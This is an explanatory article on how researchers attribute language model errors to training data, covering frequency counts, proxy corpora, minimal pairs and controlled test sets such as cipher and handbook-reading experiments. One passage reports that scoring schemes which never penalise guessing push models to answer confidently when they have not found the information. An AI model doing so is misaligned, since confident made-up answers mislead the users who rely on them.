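# Controlled behavioural tests for attributing language model errors to training data

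## What it means to attribute an error to training data

Attributing a language model's error to its training data means claiming that something the training text contained or lacked caused the error. Researchers can seldom check such a claim directly, because the text may run to trillions of words, many developers keep theirs private, and a finished model holds no record of which document led to which answer. Researchers therefore often use controlled behavioural tests, which are sets of questions that pose the same task while varying how common or familiar the material is. If the errors vary with how common or familiar the material is, that is evidence about what causes them. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly what the researchers claim.

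Suppose an employee pastes her company's staff handbook into a chat window and asks how many days of annual leave she gets. Under the handbook she gets 15, but the model answers 20.

Why 20? At least five explanations fit:

- 20 is the commoner figure in text about leave.
- The model remembers some other company's handbook, where the figure really was 20.
- The passage is hard to read, with the 15 buried in a clause about part-time staff.
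- The format of the prompt confused the model.
- The later part of its training encouraged a confident answer where "I can't find it" would have been better.

The two explanations call for different repairs. Someone who blames the passage rewrites the handbook, while someone who blames the training text has to change what goes into the next model, so wrongly blaming the training text is far more expensive.

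### How a model comes to answer 20

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of that probability, the log-probability, because the score of a whole sentence is then just the sum of the scores of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

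LP(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean likelier answers. Suppose that, given the handbook and the question, the model assigns "20" a probability of 0.6 and "15" a probability of 0.3, so the log-probabilities are about −0.51 and −1.20. If someone then tidies up the passage and the probabilities move to 0.5 and 0.4, the gap between the log-probabilities shrinks from 0.69 to 0.22. The model still answers 20, so counting right and wrong answers would miss this effect of the tidying.

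Two stages of training produce the probabilities. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. Post-training then refines the base model using instructions, human preferences or graded tasks. A model's exposure to a word, fact, sentence or task is how often, and in what form, it appeared in training.

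"The model remembers another handbook" could mean two things. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces a training passage token for token, from factual memorisation, where it has the content and can use it in other words. The paper tests for the first by giving the model the start of a training document and checking whether it produces the rest exactly, and for the second by asking about facts that appeared in its training data only within documents. A model could produce a 20 through verbatim memorisation of a stock sentence that a thousand companies have copied into their handbooks, or through factual memorisation of a detail about one particular employer.

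### What speaks for each explanation

Common numbers sometimes displace correct ones. In an experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a string of 30 but also answered 30 for a string of 29; 30 appears much more often than 29 in ordinary text. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists the substitution of one number for another among the known kinds of numerical error and treats skewed training text as a likely source. This general tendency is less helpful for the handbook, though. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites counts from the British National Corpus in which smaller numbers and multiples of 5 or 10 appear more often, and 15 is both a multiple of 5 and smaller than 20. The relevant measure would be how often each figure appears near words like "annual leave", which a general list of number frequencies doesn't include.

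*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) is the nearest real study to the handbook error. The researchers gave 31 models prompts that state a falsehood and then ask about it. For example, a prompt says that the capital of Poland is London, then asks what the capital of Poland is. On average, the models gave the memorised capital instead of the one in the text about 30% of the time. For company headquarters the figure was 7%, but a low figure is ambiguous, because a model that never stored the fact can't recall it. The researchers therefore also asked the questions without the false statement. When asked who wrote particular books, the smaller models recalled nothing, so their apparent faithfulness to the text was mostly due to ignorance. The handbook case needs the same check. If the model has no stored figure for any employer's leave, memory of another handbook can't explain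 the error.

Estimates of how often models answer from memory instead of the text they are given vary widely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results. In the first, from 2021, models answered from memory 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the second, from 2024, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent and coherent. In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, abandoning its own correct knowledge to follow a wrong document more than 60% of the time.

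Some of that spread is surely due to format. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, the rate of memorised answers moved by as much as 95 percentage points, on Qwen3-14B. They also inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised the share of answers that followed the text from 29% to 93% on Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized model, but lowered it on several models from other families. A single prompt would not reveal these effects, so it would be sensible to ask the question a few other ways before attributing the 20 to the training data.

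Wording can be hard for a model partly because its training text contained little like it. So although a passage's difficulty seems to be the one explanation for an error that has nothing to do with training, it may be related to training too. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode sentences with a simple letter-substitution cipher, a mechanical task in which the plausibility of the sentence should make no difference. Its accuracy was 21% on probable sentences and 11% on improbable ones.

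The remaining possible source is post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never lowers the score, and developers who tune a model to do well on such tests are tuning it to guess. This could explain the handbook error if the model failed to find the figure and answered anyway. It wouldn't explain why the model guessed 20 rather than 12, which would still have to be explained by common numbers or remembered handbooks. The effect of post-training also differs between developers. On the capitals task, Fouilhé and colleagues found that it lowered reliance on memory by 10 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 41 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

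### Why one accuracy figure cannot choose

Suppose the company now asks the model 1,000 questions about various handbooks and it gets 940 right. Any of the five explanations, or any mixture of them, could produce the 60 errors, so the company can't tell from the 94% score what caused them.

A better test varies only one property. For example, a tester can ask the model the same question about several versions of a handbook page, which grant 15, 17, 23 or 24 days and are otherwise identical. If a tangled clause causes the errors, the model should make about as many on every version. If the model favours common figures, it should make more errors as the printed figure gets more unusual, and its wrong answers should cluster on 20. A version that grants 20 days is a poor test of reading, since a model that ignores the handbook will get it right. To test the tangled clause, the tester keeps the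 figure at 15 and rewrites the clause. Two items that are identical except for the feature under test form a minimal pair. A matched test set consists of groups of items that pose the same task and differ, as far as possible, in only one property.

The approach took shape in the study of grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a neural network had learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They trained a small network to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong on only 0.83% of sentences from Wikipedia. A version that saw only the common nouns was wrong on 4.2%. On sentences in which the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does, the full network's error rate rose to between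 5 and 6.5%, and the nouns-only version's rose to 46%, close to chance. The overall error rates had hidden this difference because most sentences are easy. For models that only predict the next word, the researchers compared the probability of the correct verb form with that of the incorrect one, which is still the usual way to score a minimal pair.

In the entailment task, a model must decide whether one statement (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, but it did better on six of ten datasets. On SNLI, the largest, it scored 69% against 34%. The hypotheses contained words that predicted the label. In the paper's word count, all 52 hypotheses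 containing "Nobody" were labelled "contradiction", as were 88% of those containing "sleeping". The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses had to contradict captions of people doing things, and a quick way to do that is to say the people are sleeping.

Withholding part of the input has since become a routine check. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes answering a multiple-choice question from the options alone as a form of this test. Scores can be surprisingly high. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the options alone got 51% on MMMU Pro, a ten-option test about images, without seeing the images or the questions. The equivalent test for the handbook is to remove it and ask the same question.

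McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, applied the idea to large language models without training a classifier. They estimated attestation, meaning whether a statement is likely to have appeared in the training text, by asking each model whether the hypothesis was true. The three models they tested, all now old, wrongly accepted an entailment about twice as often when they had labelled the hypothesis true, and 1.6 to 2 times as often when the premise used rarer wording than the hypothesis. Memory and frequency can therefore both affect the same model, and finding one doesn't rule out the other.

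### Three claims a study may make

The claim "The model said 20 because of its training data" is too vague to test. It could mean any of three more precise claims, which researchers too easily conflate.

The weakest claim is one of association, that errors are more frequent on items with a given property. For the handbook error, the claim would be that, across many companies' handbooks, the model is wrong more often when the leave figure is a rare one. Equal error rates on rare and common figures would refute it, given enough handbooks to detect a difference of the size claimed. Fouilhé and colleagues tested an association claim, that models rely more on memory for countries that text mentions more often. It held in 17 of the 31 models by the researchers' criteria, but in Qwen3-32B, the largest, the correlation was about zero. They suggest that either a model trained on 36 trillion tokens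 has firmly stored even the obscure countries, or their frequency figures were off because they came from a public word list and not from Qwen3's own training text.

Even a solid association may have a dull explanation. Perhaps the companies that grant 17 days also write longer and messier handbooks. A test-input claim deals with this by saying what happens when the researcher changes the item: "Print a commoner figure in the same handbook, leave everything else alone, and the model will be wrong less often." If the error rate stays put, the claim fails, provided the change registered with the model at all. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, show why that proviso matters. They rebuilt a standard collection of grammatical minimal pairs with common, rare and very rare words, and counted a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability. Rare words made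 sentences much less probable for every base model, so the manipulation had worked. Yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the common and the very rare words. The claim that rare words wreck a model's grammar does badly here, and nobody can put that down to a manipulation too feeble to notice. (The average does conceal larger losses on contrasts that depend on knowing the particular word, such as whether a verb can form a passive.)

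Unlike the previous two claims, a training-data claim is about what would happen under different training. It states that the error rate would change if the training data changed in a specified way, for example, "Had the pretraining text mentioned 15 days of leave as often as 20, the model would have misread this handbook less often." To refute it, someone has to train the model again on the altered text, with everything else the same, and find the same error rate. A test-input result is not enough to establish a training-data claim, since an unusual figure might cause errors for some reason other than its rarity in training. For instance, "17½" may break into more tokens.

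*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect of training data as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. Under this definition, the altered property need not be the sole cause of an error, and the error need not disappear when the property is changed. Attributing an error to training data also doesn't require the training text to contain a false sentence. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a model pretrained on error-free text still makes errors.

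Researchers have been testing claims of this kind on grammar for some years. *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) reports on several copies of BERT, pretrained separately to isolate the effect of verb frequency. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) took nine constructions on which a small model scored below chance and replaced 1% of its pretraining text with passages that used the construction in question. Scores rose on eight of them, in one case from 20.9% to 69.4%, while the same amount of unrelated synthetic text gave no such gain. On the ninth, which concerns the placement of words like "himself", the score went from 49% to 46%. That refutes the claim for this model and this dose but leaves open whether 5% would have worked, which is why the claim has to state the change. The researchers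 chose to add text partly because they had no good way to count how often the constructions occurred in the original, and anyone who wants to blame the 20 on its frequency will have the same difficulty.

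## Measuring how often a model met something in training

Anyone who wants to attribute the handbook error to the frequency of 20 first has to decide whether to count the number itself, the number near the words "annual leave", sentences that grant 20 days, or passages in which somebody reads a figure from a policy. These counts can differ widely, as can counts taken from different sources.

### One fact, four counts

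Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, illustrate their counting with the fact that Dante was born in Florence. There are four things to count here:

- The word "Florence" turns up constantly, but some of those mentions are of Florence Nightingale or of Florence, South Carolina.
- Fewer documents mention both Dante and Florence. Some of them are about his exile from the city and never say where he was born.
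- The exact sentence "Dante was born in Florence" is rarer still. A search for it misses "the poet, a native of Florence" and every Italian version.
- Questions that ask for somebody's birthplace are a staple of quizzes, whether or not Dante comes into them.

This fact would rank as very familiar in a study that counts words, but in one that counts exact sentences it might rank below the birthplace of a minor footballer, which appears in the same templated sentence on hundreds of sports sites.

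What to count should depend on the explanation being tested. If the explanation is that the model remembers another company's handbook, for instance, researchers should count the statement that grants 20 days, not the number 20. Kinds of task are the hardest to count because no particular string marks them, though individual test questions can be searched for by their text. Xu (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, found that up to 74.2% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, appeared in web crawls.

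Kandpal and colleagues used co-occurrence, and they checked how well it identified documents that answer a question. For each of 300 quiz questions, they read one randomly chosen document that mentioned both the answer and the main name in the question. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% didn't help. So a count of 900 documents might mean that about 300 give the answer. Even so, co-occurrence did better than the simpler counts. Among questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times, the frequency of either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy. This makes sense, since a famous person's birthplace can be little known.

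Smaller decisions also affect the count. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) combines the counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.", which a naive search would treat as three countries. Studies also differ on how close together two terms must be. Kandpal and colleagues counted terms that appeared anywhere in the same document. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts years and verb tenses only within a sentence, and cuts sentences at 20 words because some training text runs for hundreds of words without punctuation.

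### Counting in the model's own corpus

Researchers can best count occurrences in the text the model trained on, which a few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training text for its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 5.9 trillion tokens for the main stage of pretraining, 100 billion for a second stage richer in maths, code and questions, and 50 or 100 billion for a third stage of long documents. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, announces five much smaller open models with intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Researchers can use checkpoints to compare what a model had trained on by a given point with what it could do then.

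Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The entries that begin with "an" are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and last. This method counts a phrase of any length in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average. An ordinary table of five-token sequences from that corpus would take up 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count six-token phrases. Precomputed tables are still useful, and *The COUNT* (2026) includes counts of short token sequences from the whole Dolma 3 corpus, which was used to pretrain Olmo 3.

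Such tools return a count for almost any query, but the count can be wrong. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation, a search for two terms together finds only cases within 100 tokens of each other, unless the user changes the setting. When a term has more than 50,000 matches, the program estimates the count from a random sample, and the documentation gives "birds AND oil" as a query that may return zero. A zero for two common words is therefore worth checking. Exact matching also ignores meaning. When Simon Willison, a software developer, asked an Olmo 3 model about himself, it made several false statements. OlmoTrace, which searches the training data for phrases from the model's output, then returned documents unrelated to him.

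Duplicate documents also complicate the count. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools to count and search in ten large corpora. In the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, more than 60% of the documents were duplicates, largely because its makers had deliberately repeated some sources. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA models, about half were. A model trained on 500 copies of a page has met that page 500 times, so a count of exposure should include every copy. But the copies all state a fact in the same words, which may well teach the model less than 500 different sentences would, so it is sensible to report both the number of occurrences and the number of distinct documents.

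Researchers can also easily count in the wrong corpus. Elazar and colleagues mark six of their ten corpora as inexact matches for the models usually associated with them. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) studies OLMo 2 models but searches Dolma v1.7, a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens for which an index already existed. OLMo 2's pretraining mix is a different collection, of 4.6 trillion tokens. A similar mistake is possible with Olmo 3, because InfoQ (2025) gives the size of Dolma 3 as 9.3 trillion tokens, while the mix Olmo 3 trained on has 5.9 trillion.

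### Proxy counts and the Zipf scale

Researchers can't search the training corpus of most commercial models, so they use proxy counts, which are frequencies from some other collection of text. McKenna and colleagues took theirs from Google N-grams, which records how often phrases appear in scanned books, and averaged the frequencies from 1950 to 2019. They compared two phrases only when their frequencies were far apart, so that small errors in the proxy wouldn't affect which phrase counted as rarer.

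Raw counts from different collections aren't comparable. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama and, in the examples in the documentation of infini-gram mini, 3,202,538 times in one large web collection and 893,632 times in another. The first step is to turn the count into a rate. RedPajama has about 1.386 trillion tokens, so the phrase occurs roughly 1.7 times per million. The second step is usually a logarithm, and for words the customary version is the Zipf scale:

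Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per million words) + 3

A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in frequency. "University of Washington" scores about 3.2, which is slightly too low because tokens are shorter than words. The scale is logarithmic because going from 10 mentions to 100 probably affects a model more than going from 10,000 to 10,090.

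White and Arase took the Zipf values for their grammar test from wordfreq, a free software library. Their common words ranged from 3.5 to 5.5, their rare words from 2.4 to 3.2 and their very rare words from 1.2 to 2.2. They looked up each form separately, so "walks" and "walked" have their own values. The median very rare word scored 1.85, or about one occurrence in 14 million words, which comes to some 70,000 occurrences in a trillion words of similar text. Models have usually seen the words that this literature calls "rare" many times.

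A proxy is easy to use, gives every model the same scale, and can be easily checked by other researchers. It is harder to tell how closely it matches a model's real exposure, but some evidence is reassuring. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same quiz questions in five collections, including Wikipedia and the Pile, and the rank correlations between the counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. White and Arase also found that average log-probability fell steadily as words became rarer, across their whole Zipf range. However, this trend is in averages, so wordfreq could still be quite inaccurate for any one word. A list of word frequencies is also little help with whole statements or pairs of names.

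### Using the model as its own record

Another option is to ask the model whether a statement is true, as McKenna and colleagues did to estimate attestation. This works on closed models, and it can detect a fact that appeared in training only in paraphrase or in another language. But a model can label a statement true even if it never appeared in training. For example, any decent model will classify "Florence has fewer inhabitants than Tokyo" as true, but it could have inferred this from other facts. The answer also doesn't distinguish a fact that appeared 50 times in training from one that appeared 50,000 times.

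The model's log-probability for a word or sentence is a much finer measure, but it is not a frequency, because it also depends on grammar, context and length. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) follows a small Pythia model, trained on the Pile, through its early training. It compares how well a word's surprisal (its negative log-probability in context) and its frequency in the training data predict how novel a metaphor is. The correlation between surprisal and novelty peaked at 0.62 after 268 million tokens and had dropped to 0.46 by 15 billion, while the correlation for frequency stayed at about 0.63 throughout. One possible explanation is that a barely trained model has learnt little besides how common words are, and that context later becomes the main influence on its predictions.

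Post-training makes log-probabilities even harder to interpret. White and Arase found that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B gave the grammatical sentence the higher log-probability only 58.9% of the time, against 77.4% for the base model. When they asked the tuned model whether each sentence was acceptable, and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes", it was right 88.3% of the time. Log-probability is therefore a poor substitute for a count, and it isn't available for some commercial models. It works better as a manipulation check, a measurement showing that the property a researcher meant to vary did vary for the model.

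### What the counts have shown

In the influential *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested arithmetic in three models trained on the Pile, so they could count how often numbers appeared in the models' own training data. They asked questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, and ranked the first numbers by how often each appeared in the Pile. They then subtracted the accuracy on the least frequent tenth of these numbers from the accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

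For GPT-J-6B, the largest of the three, the gap in multiplication was between 70.8 and 77.6 points, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. The model's overall accuracy on multiplication was only about 40%, so it was doing well on some numbers and failing almost completely on others. On addition questions, which it got right about 90% of the time, the gap was 15 to 17 points. Ranking the questions by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within five words of each other widened the multiplication gap to between 82.6 and 89.9 points. All the numbers were among the 200 most frequent in the Pile, and even the least common appeared millions of times.

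These results show only an association, and Razeghi and colleagues say that they make no causal claim. The small and round numbers that are common in text are also easier to multiply. Frequency correlates with other properties outside arithmetic too. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that, in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2-13B, the number of mentions of a country correlates at 0.62 with its area, both on log scales. A model that always named the more frequently mentioned country as the larger would therefore often be right.

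Kandpal and colleagues studied facts rather than sums. They labelled 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognises names, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then compared accuracy on quiz questions with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

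To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at human accuracy on a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. However, they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so this shows that the rare questions were easy to look up, not that they would be easy to remember. The team also retrained a model without the relevant documents, which gave a better answer.

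*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares corpora instead of questions, training models of the same size on 60 billion tokens from different web collections. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, accuracy was 73.7% after training on FineWeb-Edu, 70.2% after DCLM and 60.8% after C4. Practically every word in the test occurred at least once in all three collections, so the presence or absence of words could not explain these differences. Average word frequency ranked the collections in the same order as accuracy, but the sizes of the gaps did not match. The test's words were only slightly rarer in C4 than in DCLM, yet accuracy was over 9 points lower. The frequency gap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM was more than three times as large, but their accuracy differed by less than 4 points, so something else about the collections must also matter.

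In *Lexical Popularity*, the most direct recent successor to the work on arithmetic, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested two OLMo and two Pythia models on eight tasks. Four tasks tested grammar, and the other four required the model to give a missing last word, a practical solution, a likely cause or effect, or what a pronoun refers to. They counted how often each seven-token sequence in a test item appeared in the model's own corpus, then scored the sequence from 1 to 10 according to where its count fell among all the counts for that test. The item's popularity is the average of these scores. Where the model had to choose between two options, they used the difference in popularity between the right and the wrong one.

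They then split the items at the median popularity. On PIQA, the test of practical solutions, accuracy differed by up to 20% between the more popular and the less popular half. On grammar the difference was marginal, though this may be partly because of how popularity was counted. Grammar tests consist of invented sentences such as "Raymond hasn't referenced himself", whose seven-token sequences hardly occur anywhere. The grammar items that models got wrong after rewording had average popularity scores between 1.1 and 2.7 in their original versions, on a scale that starts at 1, so their popularity had little room to vary.

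In a second experiment, Ruzzetti and colleagues replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, most of them rarer. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27.5% of its original value on three of the four non-grammatical tasks, and by 7 to 16% on grammar. OLMo 7B, for example, went from 85% to 65% on the questions about causes and effects. But some swaps also made sentences awkward or changed their meaning. "The woman was arrested" became "The woman was collared", and "explore that museum" became "search that museum". In the missing-word test, a swap could change the word that the model had to produce. Models lost far less accuracy on White and Arase's rare-word sentences, which were built with much more care for the grammar, so some of the drop here probably comes from awkward substitutions.

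Ruzzetti and colleagues also tried to predict the models' errors from standard measures of verbatim memorisation, but did no better than always guessing that the model would be right. Popularity counts and memorisation scores are therefore not interchangeable.

### How a bad count shrinks an effect

Suppose that a model's accuracy really rises by 6 points for each tenfold increase in exposure, and that a researcher has only a proxy. Say the true log-frequencies of the items have a variance of 1, and the proxy adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. The proxy then has a variance of 1.5, of which only 1 reflects exposure, and the slope shrinks in that proportion:

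6 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 4 points per tenfold increase

Some items have a high proxy count only by luck. Their true exposure is closer to the average than it looks, and so is the model's accuracy on them. This flattens the fitted line, and collecting more items doesn't correct it.

In this example the proxy and the true log-frequency correlate at about 0.82. If the correlation were 0.87, the lowest that Kandpal and colleagues found between collections, the slope would be about 4.5. At 0.97 it would be 5.6. A researcher who can count a sample of the items in a real training corpus can estimate the noise and correct for it, dividing the observed slope of 4 by two-thirds to recover 6. The correction assumes that the noise is unrelated to the items. If a proxy built from books undercounts programming terms, and the model happens to be good at programming, the error could distort the slope in ways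 that this formula doesn't cover.

Sorting items into groups doesn't avoid the problem. Take 100 common and 100 rare items, with true accuracies of 80% and 60%, and suppose that 10% of each group belong in the other. The "common" group then holds 90 common items and 10 rare ones:

"common" group: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%

"rare" group: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 80% = 62%

A true gap of 20 points is measured as 16. The gap shrinks less if the misfiled items are borderline cases, on which the model does about equally well whichever group they are put in. Leaving a space between the groups reduces misfiling, but the space has to be wide relative to the proxy's noise. The noise in the first example has a standard deviation of about 0.7 on the log scale, a factor of five, whereas White and Arase's common and rare bands are only 0.3 apart.

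Both errors pull the result towards zero, so when the proxy is crude, finding a large effect is more convincing than finding none. A crude proxy is one possible reason for the near-zero correlation that Fouilhé and colleagues found in Qwen3-32B.

### What nobody can count

The most obvious gap is that some training corpora are undisclosed. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues reported results in an appendix using counts from OpenWebText, a small open collection, scaled up to the size of GPT-3's training data. Scaling multiplies every count by the same number, so it can't correct how the facts rank by frequency, and the count for a fact missing from the small collection stays at zero.

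Post-training data is usually secret too, although it is public for OLMo 2 and for a version of Llama 3 8B whose pretraining text hasn't been released. But when a model is trained on graded tasks, it writes much of the training text itself, so the published prompts are only part of what it learnt from. A researcher can sometimes compare checkpoints instead of counting. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with OLMo and Apertus models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. If an error first appears after one of those stages, the frequency of a word in the pretraining text can't fully explain it.

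String searches miss paraphrases and translations even when every document is public. BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, but Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part, so an Italian page about Dante's birthplace was not counted. Searching for names instead of sentences catches many English paraphrases but also returns irrelevant documents. It still misses "the author of the *Divine Comedy* came from the city on the Arno", which gives the fact without naming Dante or Florence.

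## Building test sets that differ only in how common the material is

Researchers who know how often something appears in a model's training data still need a set of questions that differ only in that frequency. Such sets are hard to build because common and rare material also tends to differ in length, difficulty and how natural it sounds.

### A test for the handbook error

Suppose researchers suspect that the model misreads the handbook because 15 is a rarer leave figure than 20. They first fix the task and the rule for a correct answer. The model reads one page of a handbook, and the correct answer is the number of days the page grants. The rule should be the same for every item and shouldn't depend on what is usual in the world. "How much leave is she likely to get?" would be a bad question, because 20 might well be the correct answer to it.

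Next they choose the property to vary, here the number of times each figure appears near the words "annual leave", and generate items at several levels of it. With only a common group and a rare group, any other difference between the two could explain a gap in accuracy. With four or five levels, far fewer other differences rise and fall with frequency. Each level also needs several figures, since any single number has its own oddities (24 is also the number of hours in a day). Every figure should appear on every page, so that a badly written page lowers accuracy by about as much at every level. Forty pages and twelve figures make 480 items.

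The items must also match in the number of steps they require and in length, counted in both words and tokens, because tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces. A page that reads "14 days plus one for each year of service" requires an addition, so the researchers can't compare it with a page that prints 17.

Researchers run a manipulation check before looking at any errors. With an open model, they can measure the log-probability of each figure in the gap in "Employees receive … days of annual leave", without any handbook. If the model assigns 17 about the same probability as 25, the figures that the researchers labelled as rare are not rare for this model.

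Finally, researchers add contrasts in which they expect no effect. In a test that asks for the leave figure in a handbook, they might print the same figures as locker numbers. If the errors still follow how often each figure appears as a leave allowance, something about the digits is causing them, not the association with leave. A contrast that should show a large effect also helps, such as asking for the leave figure without supplying the handbook. If frequency makes no difference even then, the test is probably too weak to detect anything.

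### Varying the task, the output and the input separately

McCoy and colleagues built the best-known tests of this kind in 2023. They expected a system trained to predict text to do better with common material even when how common it is shouldn't matter, so they mostly chose tasks that a short mechanical procedure can solve. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?".

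The researchers varied how common the task was by changing the number of places each letter was shifted, while keeping the answers the same. To vary the probability of the output, they kept a shift of 13 and had the models decode messages into either ordinary or odd sentences. To vary the probability of the input, they had the models encode those sentences instead.

The researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. To make a second set, they used RoBERTa, an older language model, to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. To make a third, they shuffled the words in each sentence of the second set, except the first and last. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They used GPT-2, another older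 model, to confirm that the decoded sentences differed in probability across the three sets, while the enciphered versions were about equally improbable.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on some of the contrasts that McCoy and colleagues tested.

| What varied | Task | More common or probable | Less common or probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decoding a 13-letter shift | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
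| Output | Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output | Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Input | Encoding with a 13-letter shift | 21% | 11% |
| Input | Giving a public figure's birthday | 99% | 23% |
| Task | Encoding Pig Latin, by variant | 42% | 23% |
| Task | Acronyms from first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Task | Applying a linear function | 33% | 0% |
| Task | Sorting words alphabetically or in reverse | 80% | 32% |
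| Task | Sorting numbers, descending or ascending | 80% | 82% |

The largest effects of output probability come from comparing ordinary sentences with shuffled ones, which are ungrammatical as well as improbable. The acronym test is better controlled because every answer was a real word of seven letters and two tokens, such as STOPPED or GAMELIN, and the words that supplied the letters were equally common throughout. The gap between common and rare answers in that test was only 9 points, so some of the larger gaps may reflect broken grammar more than rarity.

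A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar-looking one that was grammatical but odd, enciphered the result and asked the models to decode it. One message read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the original, more probable sentence more often than the correct one. This is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the researchers had predicted which wrong answer the models would give.

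To find out how common each version of the task is, McCoy and colleagues counted cipher shifts in C4, a collection of web text. The three most common were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any other shift. It did worst of the three on 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have held more explanations of ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4.

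McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models for the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They compared the 13-letter shift with a 12-letter shift, which is over 100 times rarer in web text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 all decoded the 13-letter shift significantly better. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it seems to have learned something closer to a general method. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored near zero on both shifts, so their results can't show an effect of frequency.

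The two linear functions use the same design. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples are common in text written for readers in several countries. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 has no particular use. Given 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 for the first function, but for the second it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The same inputs give different outputs under the two functions, so GPT-4 might have done worse on the rare function only because its answers were rarer numbers. The researchers therefore repeated the test with inputs chosen to make the outputs identical, and GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one.

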